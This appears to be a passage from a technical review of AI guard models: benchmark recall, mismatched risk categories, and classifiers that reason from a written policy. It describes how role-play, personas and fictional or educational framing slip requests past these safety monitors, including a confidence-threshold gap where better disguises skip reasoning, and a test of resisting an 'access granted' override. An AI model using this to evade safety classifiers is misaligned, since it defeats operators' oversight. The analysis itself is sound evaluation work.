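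The results on EU data protection rules don't fit this explanation. Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 all have a privacy category, yet recall fell from 60.2% to 24.5% to 3.4%. Meta's training data, the category's definition or the model's effective threshold must therefore have mattered more than the category's name.

Kang and colleagues also scored the four Llama Guard versions on 23 risk categories from Instagram, which Meta owns. Average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in Llama Guard 4. Much of the gain came from subjects that the first version's list barely covered, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692. Lengthening the list evidently did little for subjects that every version lists, such as hate speech, where Llama Guard 4 scored 0.734, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 0.777.

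### A benchmark made mostly of toxic web text

Harsh and colleagues at the AI company Domyn tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English samples. They defined eight categories of their own under the broad safety heading of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology risk framework: violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. In their main results, Qwen3Guard 4B had 84.0% recall, compared with 45.5% for Google's ShieldGemma 2B and 33.3% for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

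Of the 43,393 unsafe samples, 31,583 (73%) come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that Google's Perspective API had scored on several kinds of toxicity. Harsh and colleagues labeled one of these samples unsafe if its highest score, excluding flirtation, was above 0.5. Another 11,553 come from BeaverTails, a dataset with human labels. Only 257 come from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist of plain harmful requests.

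Recall varies greatly between the four sources:

| Guard model | All sources | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 84.0% | 80.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 54.5% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 73.8% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 68.8% | 62.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 45.5% | 37.9% | 65.3% | 81.6% | 89.0% |
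| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 33.3% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 92.2% | 92.9% |

Llama Guard 4 caught more than 90% of the plain harmful requests but 22% of the toxic web text. If the four sources had equal weight, its recall would be 68% and Qwen3Guard's would be 82%, which would shrink the gap between them from 51 points to about 15.

The labels on the web text are also uncertain. Each score averages two parts of a text, a prompt and its continuation. If the prompt scores 0.3 and the continuation 0.8, the average is 0.55 and the sample counts as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues write that they evaluated only prompts. If the guard models received only the prompt, a model could be marked wrong for passing the first half of a sentence when only the second half was offensive.

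Many samples were close to the line as well. Raising the labeling threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would turn 17,994 of the 31,583 unsafe web texts into safe ones. Harsh and colleagues published recall at several thresholds, which is enough to estimate recall within each range of scores:

| Highest toxicity score | Samples | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma, 2B | Qwen3Guard, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 17,994 | 19% | 32% | 76% |
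| 0.6 to 0.7 | 6,027 | 23% | 36% | 82% |
| Above 0.7 | 7,562 | 29% | 54% | 89% |

Borderline samples lowered every model's recall, ShieldGemma's most of all. But Llama Guard 4 flagged only 29% of even the most toxic texts, so doubtful labels near the threshold can't be the main reason for its low score.

### Keyword matching or a different list

Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 missed 18.9% of items in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones. To explain the gap, they suggest that the model relies on matching keywords instead of understanding meaning.

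The paper doesn't specify which categories belong to which group, but the miss rates strongly suggest the split. Llama Guard 4 missed 19.3% of violence and 18.5% of self-harm, an average of 18.9%. It missed 81.4% of harassment, 87.9% of profanity and 79.5% of threats, an average of 82.9%. Profanity therefore seems to count as implicit, which is odd because swear words are the easiest harm to find with a list of keywords. A model that matched keywords should do well on profanity, but Llama Guard 4 did worse on it than on any other category.

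EthicalEye, a small classifier for toxic language, had results closer to what one would expect from keyword matching. It caught 92.3% of profanity and 18.6% of violence, while Llama Guard 4 caught 12.1% and 80.7%. Llama Guard 4's results give little support to the theory that it matches keywords, though they don't prove that it understands violent requests.

If mismatched lists are the reason instead, each model's recall should be low where its own policy has no matching category:

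| Benchmark category | Llama Guard 4 | In its list? | ShieldGemma, 2B | In its principles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.5% | Yes | 96.0% | Yes, under dangerous content |
| Violence | 80.7% | Yes, as violent crimes | 69.7% | Partly, under dangerous content |
| Health misinformation | 57.4% | Partly, under specialised advice | 54.8% | No |
| Hate speech | 32.8% | Yes | 65.0% | Yes |
| Sexual content | 29.7% | Yes | 64.3% | Yes |
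| Threats | 20.5% | Partly, under violent crimes | 34.3% | Yes, under harassment |
| Harassment | 18.6% | No | 16.5% | Yes |
| Profanity | 12.1% | No | 14.4% | No |

Mismatched categories explain Llama Guard 4's lowest recall scores fairly well, since these are for harassment and profanity, the two categories missing from its list. However, the model also missed about 70% of hate speech and sexual content, which are on its list.

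ShieldGemma is a better test of whether missing categories explain the misses, because Google trained it on harassment and publishes a harassment principle. It still caught only 16.5% of the harassment samples, far below its recall on health misinformation, which no principle covers. It also missed about two thirds of the physical threats, which are Google's first example of harassment, so a missing category can't explain either result.

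ShieldGemma and Perspective may disagree because they define harmful text differently. The harassment principle in *ShieldGemma* covers only abusive content "targeting another individual", while Perspective can give a high score to a rude sentence that insults a football team or nobody in particular. The categories also overlap. When Google had GPT-4 apply its definitions, GPT-4 marked 76% of the hate speech in Google's test as harassment too.

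The set-up could also have lowered ShieldGemma's recall. Google strongly advises operators to use the model only for its "Yes" and "No" scores, but Harsh and colleagues had it generate an answer, and they don't say which principles they put in the input. They also used the smallest version. Google's own test set had only 239 examples of harassment, so there was already little evidence that ShieldGemma detects it reliably.

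Another result suggests that mismatched category lists are not the only problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy from the operator, and Harsh and colleagues gave it policies written for the benchmark's own categories. It still missed 75.1% of the unsafe samples, including 63.5% of the violent ones. Either the policies defined unsafe content differently from the benchmark's labels, or the model applied them badly.

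The source of the samples fits the results better than either theory. In this benchmark, all the self-harm samples come from BeaverTails, while profanity and threats come mainly from the web text. Comparing categories therefore largely means comparing hand-labeled requests with web text scored by a program. The published counts don't allow a cleaner separation, because the categories total 78,380 samples, although the paper presents them as a breakdown of 43,393 unsafe samples.

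### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Alibaba added Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label for content whose status depends on context or on the operator's rules. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, and Qwen3Guard's first place depends on that decision:

| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | 61.33% | About 7% |
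| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | 75.63% | About 46% |

Under the stricter reading of "unsafe", Qwen3Guard would rank tenth of the 14 models, about one point above ShieldGemma. The false-positive rates in the last column are calculated from recall and precision. Harsh and colleagues argue that missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content, which is reasonable for some operators. But Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate of 46% would make a chatbot close to unusable, and it should be reported alongside the claim that the model performs best. The same calculation gives Llama Guard 4 a rate of about 11%, although a chart in the paper implies about 27%.

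Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", carried little information on this benchmark. Qwen3Guard labeled about 30,200 samples controversial, and roughly 53% of them were unsafe according to the benchmark, compared with 54.7% of all samples. An operator who blocked the controversial samples would have blocked almost as many safe samples as unsafe ones.

On ServiceNow's benchmarks of harmful content, the same switch raised recall by only 7 points. The 37-point jump here is probably due to the amount of text that is rude but not dangerous. Operators often disagree about insults, so "controversial" may be the most accurate label a guard model can give them.

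Role-play creates many such cases. A novelist's question about poisons or a villain's abusive speech could reasonably get the middle label. If a tester counts that label as unsafe, Qwen3Guard may look very good at detecting harmful role-play and very bad at passing harmless fiction. Results reported under only one rule could therefore reflect the tester's choice more than the model. Harsh and colleagues don't address this problem directly, since all their safe samples are web text and none is a harmless story or persona prompt.

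### How much of the role-play problem this explains

Mismatched categories can explain why guard models rank differently from one test to the next, as well as some apparent misses on role-play prompts. If a dataset labels crude humour, a gory scene or a rule-breaking persona as unsafe, a guard model whose policy allows them will be marked as missing them, however well it handles fiction. A guard model that lists jailbreaking as a category has an advantage on such a test.

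But a category mismatch affects plain and disguised requests equally. If Llama Guard 4 has no category for insults, it should pass both a plain insult and the same insult in a story. When a model flags a plain request but misses it inside a role-play prompt, its category list can't explain the miss, as long as the request still asks for the same thing. Llama Guard 3's categories therefore can't account for its 24-point drop in *DecipherGuard*, which used the same requests in both forms, though most of that drop came from encoding and translation.

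The results for Llama Guard 4 support the same conclusion, though less firmly. It caught 92% to 93% of the plain requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. In the test by Chang and colleagues, it caught only 49.0% of the harmful instructions in the AIM persona, even with a second chance to flag the reply. The two tests used different requests, and Harsh and colleagues had removed cybercrime, illegal goods and weapons from theirs. People often use role-play to ask for those things, so the difference in subject could explain part of the gap.

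Sometimes the story changes which rule applies. The abusive letter in the village comedy targets a character, and Google's harassment principle doesn't settle whether a character counts as "another individual". A guard model that passes the comedy may have missed the abuse because of the fictional framing, or it may have applied the policy literally. More training on disguised requests wouldn't settle the correct label, because someone has to decide whether a letter that could be sent to a real person is still a violation when a fictional landlady reads it aloud.

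Testers can remove most of the effect of mismatched lists by first running every harmful request in plain form and keeping only those that the guard model flags. Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 plain requests, but only 45 of those 60 once the tester wraps them in stories. The stories hid a quarter of the requests that the model could otherwise detect. The 40 requests it missed in plain form may fall outside its list or may simply be hard to recognise, so the tester should count them separately as requests the model doesn't cover. Testing with each model's own categories would give every model a different set of requests, so the tester should also report results on the requests that all the models flag in plain form.

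## Guard models that reason from a written policy

In a newer design, the operator writes the whole policy in ordinary language, and the guard model reasons about it in text before giving a verdict. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also read a list of categories or a principle with each message, but they give a verdict in the first word of their output. An operator can decide in a written policy whether an abusive letter is still a violation when a fictional character reads it aloud, but the guard model then has to apply that decision to stories it has never seen.

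### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. The input is a policy plus the text to classify, which can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. The model works through the policy step by step in a chain of thought, then gives a label. The operator can read the chain of thought and set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

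OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts reasoning from a written policy with the approach of traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy behind their training labels and must infer it from thousands of examples. Changing a traditional classifier's policy therefore requires retraining, while the operator of gpt-oss-safeguard only has to edit the policy text. The model is an open-weight version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding labels that matched human experts' judgments.

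OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, in which an answer counts only if the label is right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while the general gpt-oss models they came from scored about 32%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score only about 47%.

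On ToxicChat, which includes some persona prompts, the smaller model had an F1 of 79.9% and the larger one 79.3%. Like Meta and Google, OpenAI didn't report results for its jailbreak prompts separately. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's report measure how the models behave as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. This matters for well-known personas because developers can easily collect or generate that many examples of them. Reasoning is better suited to stories written for a single request.

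The other limit OpenAI states is the time and computing power that reasoning takes. OpenAI says safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To save time and money, the company first runs small, fast classifiers for topics such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they flag. A disguised request can therefore get through without reaching the reasoning model. If the fast classifier flags 80% of harmful stories and the reasoning model catches 95% of those, the whole system catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. Even a perfect reasoning model would raise that only to 80%. OpenAI sets its fast classifiers for high recall, which reduces this loss.

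### A policy clause on fiction

The argument for reasoning is that the model can write down what the user would actually get. For the old cook's story, it can note that the dialogue would contain the soup recipe, and then apply the operator's rule to the recipe instead of the story. The restaurant could use a clause like this one:

> Users may request fiction, give the chatbot a persona or ask hypothetical questions. Judge what the requested text would enable outside the fiction. Label the message UNSAFE if a full answer would have to include the soup's ingredients with amounts, or steps exact enough to reproduce it. Otherwise label it SAFE. A fictional setting or a stated purpose does not change the label.

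A user might ask for a story in which the old cook refuses to reveal the recipe and her apprentice spends the night guessing. This message is safe because a full answer needs no amounts. If the user asks for a version where she teaches the apprentice measure by measure, the message is unsafe because the dialogue has to include the amounts. The Bruno persona is safe until the user fills in its blank question with the one about the recipe.

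A request for a scene in which the two make the soup together is harder to classify, because the chatbot could describe the steam and the copper pots or write out the recipe. Under this clause the prompt is safe, and the operator has to check the reply.

The clause also works better for instructions than for harmful wording. The abusive letter to Martin contains no instructions, but the user can still print and deliver it. To catch it, the operator would need another rule, for example that a passage counts as abuse if it would be abusive when sent to a real person. That rule would also flag many villains' speeches.

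Such rules easily become ambiguous, as one published policy shows. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared guard models on 7,232 prompts from WildGuard's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound alarming. Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested, but describes its analysis as independent.

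Its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard treats fiction as a "benign mention" if the user isn't seeking to enable harm. A later line lists fiction as safe without repeating that condition. Read as a whole, the policy makes a harmful request framed as fiction a violation, because the user is still asking for harmful content. But a model that relied on the later line could label anything that looks like a story as safe. None of the policy's six examples shows a harmful request framed as fiction; the closest is a harmless romance scene. The comparison averages F1 over whole datasets, so its headline scores don't show how the model interpreted the rule on fiction.

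### How much the policy affects the result

OpenAI tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat with a short policy OpenAI had written, and the F1 was 79.9%. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Alibaba tested the same model with the standards used to label Alibaba's own training data, and the F1 was 71.0%. A policy that fits ToxicChat's labels less well would produce this kind of drop, though other settings may also have differed. The choice of policy may also have contributed to the 24.9% recall that Harsh and colleagues measured for gpt-oss-safeguard.

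YuFeng-XGuard, which Alibaba released in January 2026, has 28 built-in risk categories. The first token it outputs gives the verdict, either "safe" or one of these categories, and the probability of that token is the confidence score. An operator can set a different threshold for each category. The model can stop after the first token or go on to explain its choice, but the explanation can't change the verdict because it is generated afterward.

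The 8-billion-parameter version also accepts temporary rules that add a category, or widen or narrow an existing one. To train this, Alibaba had a language model write rules for existing examples, some of which kept the original label and some of which reversed it. Alibaba then tested the ability on two benchmarks of its own:

| Model | New category: recall | New category: precision | Changed category: recall | Changed category: precision |
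|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |

Qwen3-8B is a general chatbot, so its two rows compare the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped a great deal, especially with changed categories, where the model flagged almost nothing without it.

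The low precision on changed categories is a bad sign for fiction, because an exemption for stories narrows a category. If half the items in that benchmark violated the changed policy, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about 88% of the items that the policy allowed:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.95 × 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 88%

The same calculation gives about 48% for YuFeng-XGuard. The benchmark combines widened and narrowed categories, so the errors may not come mainly from exemptions. Still, an operator who exempts violent fiction should test whether the guard model follows the exemption.

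### Training on the same text under different rules

*SingGuard* (2026) describes a family of guard models from Ant Group that handle both text and images. The developers changed the rules for a training item and then relabeled it under the new rules. For example, the duel scene in which a soldier loses an arm would be unsafe under a rule against graphic injury but safe if the rule exempted fiction. The text is the same in both cases, so the model can't get both labels right by memorising that such scenes are unsafe.

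Meta had similarly deleted categories from Llama Guard's input and changed the labels to "safe". SingGuard's developers also rewrote the rules themselves, adding exemptions, widening definitions and changing what counts as evidence of intent.

SingGuard's developers tested it with changing rules, and its slowest mode was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Their benchmark includes narrative and role-play attacks, but the overall averages don't isolate them.

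SingGuard has a fast mode that gives a verdict immediately, a slow mode that checks the text against each rule in turn, and a hybrid mode that reasons only when the first verdict is uncertain. The hybrid mode calculates its confidence in a first verdict of "safe" the way ShieldGemma calculates its score, with "safe" and "unsafe" in place of "Yes" and "No", and reasons only if the result is below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.90, a clumsy story with a confidence of 0.70 would get a full check, while a convincing one with a confidence of 0.96 would pass immediately. A better disguise therefore makes the model less likely to reason about the text. This is a practical concern because Liu and colleagues found that the guard models they tested had poorly calibrated confidence on jailbreak prompts.

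### Results with and without reasoning

The fairest way to measure the benefit of reasoning is to train the same base model on the same data with and without it. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, did this at NVIDIA with Llama-3.1-8B and WildGuard's training data. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, saw the correct label for each example and wrote an explanation, and they trained the guard model to produce such explanations before its verdict. These are the average F1 scores:

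| Guard model | Standard safety tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |

DynaGuardrail and CoSA test custom policies. Sreedhar and colleagues report a gain of 3–4% on the two together, nearly all of it from CoSA, where the gain is 6.4 points. CoSA's "personas" are settings in which an operator might use a chatbot, such as a game that allows slurs or a film project that allows graphic descriptions. The CoSA result is therefore evidence that reasoning helps a guard model follow an operator's exceptions, including some for fiction, but it doesn't show whether reasoning helps when users hide a harmful request in a story.

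Reasoning added less than one point on the standard tests. These tests include some role-play, since half of the prompts in WildGuard's test set are disguised, but the averages combine role-play with other prompts.

Sreedhar and colleagues also suggest that reasoning makes a guard model less dependent on complex training prompts, which would let developers worry less about collecting disguised examples such as role-plays. Their scores don't show this, however. They trained another version on Aegis 2.0, a dataset with fewer jailbreaks and role-plays than WildGuard's, and it scored 0.846 on the standard tests, slightly above the 0.841 with WildGuard's data. But the original Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard models, which don't reason, scored 0.837 and 0.832 on the same tests, so the Aegis 2.0 model was not behind even without reasoning.

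In a more direct experiment, Alibaba had an experimental version of YuFeng-XGuard judge attack prompts either immediately or after writing an explanation. Writing the explanation first slightly lowered F1, from 93.7% to 92.5%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels, it made almost no difference, with F1 at 93.8% for immediate verdicts and 94.1% with the explanation first.

Alibaba's comparison with other guard models points the same way. These are F1 scores on attacks from S-Eval, the benchmark behind TRACE's harmful prompts, which mixes role-play with other disguises:

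| Guard model | Attack prompts | Replies to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 44.4 | 27.7 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 77.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 85.9 | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 94.3 | 82.3 |

gpt-oss-safeguard was far better than Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma but less than a point above Qwen3Guard on prompts. Its lead over Qwen3Guard on replies was 9 points, so reasoning may help more when the harmful text is already there to read. YuFeng-XGuard scored highest even though it gives its verdict first. It had an advantage, because S-Eval supplied its risk categories and much of its training data, and gpt-oss-safeguard had to work from Alibaba's standards. Even so, a guard model evidently doesn't need to reason in text to do well on these attacks if its training covers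 similar ones.

### When the reasoning goes wrong

Reasoning about a story can also lead the guard model to accept the story's excuse. If the user claims to be preparing a lecture on trade secrets, the model may write that the purpose is educational and conclude that the request is safe. A policy can forbid this, as the sample clause does, but that works only if the model follows the policy rather than the text it is judging.

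In a similar test by OpenAI, a system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the general model it came from. For the larger pair, the figures were 72.8% and 78.0%. OpenAI doesn't know why the guard models did worse. They were acting as chatbots, so the rates don't carry over to classification, but the test may still be relevant because persona prompts also consist largely of instructions. Young had already found that some guard models adopted a persona instead of labeling it.

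*SingGuard* warns that when a model writes "safe" or "unsafe" before its reasoning, the reasoning may only justify that verdict. For example, a model that first labels the old cook's story "safe" might then explain why it is harmless fiction. To reduce this effect, SingGuard's training used reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer but left the first verdict out of the update, so the model could learn to correct a wrong first verdict.

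The verdict can also contradict the reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models that identify a harmful request in their reasoning and then label it safe, and others that find nothing wrong and label the text unsafe. In the soup example, the model would write that the apprentice's lesson contains the recipe and still let the message through.

Wang and colleagues measure this with a two-part consistency score, based on whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. F1 was also lower on texts with lower scores. They train their own system, ConsisGuard, on explanations that scored well on both parts, then adjust it further so that the internal activity behind its reasoning stays linked to the activity behind its verdict.

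The 7-billion-parameter ConsisGuard classified prompts only slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, with an average F1 of 81.6% compared with 80.8%. The experiments also show that models with similar consistency can differ in accuracy. One version without the selected explanations had a consistency score of 9.13 and an F1 of 75.9%, while another without the internal adjustment had a consistency score of 9.11 and an F1 of 81.1%. A guard model that accepts the lecture excuse and labels the request safe is still perfectly consistent if its reasoning misreads the policy in a way that supports that label.

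Operators should be careful about using the chain of thought as an explanation. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A reviewer who wants to know why the model passed a story should compare the reasoning with both the policy and the verdict.

### The added delay

Sreedhar and colleagues found that classifying an item without reasoning took an average of 0.019 seconds. Compared with that baseline, full reasoning of about 300 tokens increased the time by 170.7%, to about 0.051 seconds, and one sentence of about 15 tokens increased it by 34.9%, to about 0.026 seconds. The tests used eight data-center graphics cards that processed many items at once, so a single user would probably wait longer.

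One-sentence reasoning matched full reasoning on the standard tests, but gave only about 30% of the gain on CoSA. The operator of a fiction site, who most needs the model to follow unusual exceptions, would therefore have to use full reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model that can switch reasoning on and off, and they recommend turning it on when the policy differs from the one in training. This saves a lot of computation on a general chatbot whose policy rarely changes. But a fiction site's own rules would differ from the training policy for every message, so the operator could hardly ever turn reasoning off.
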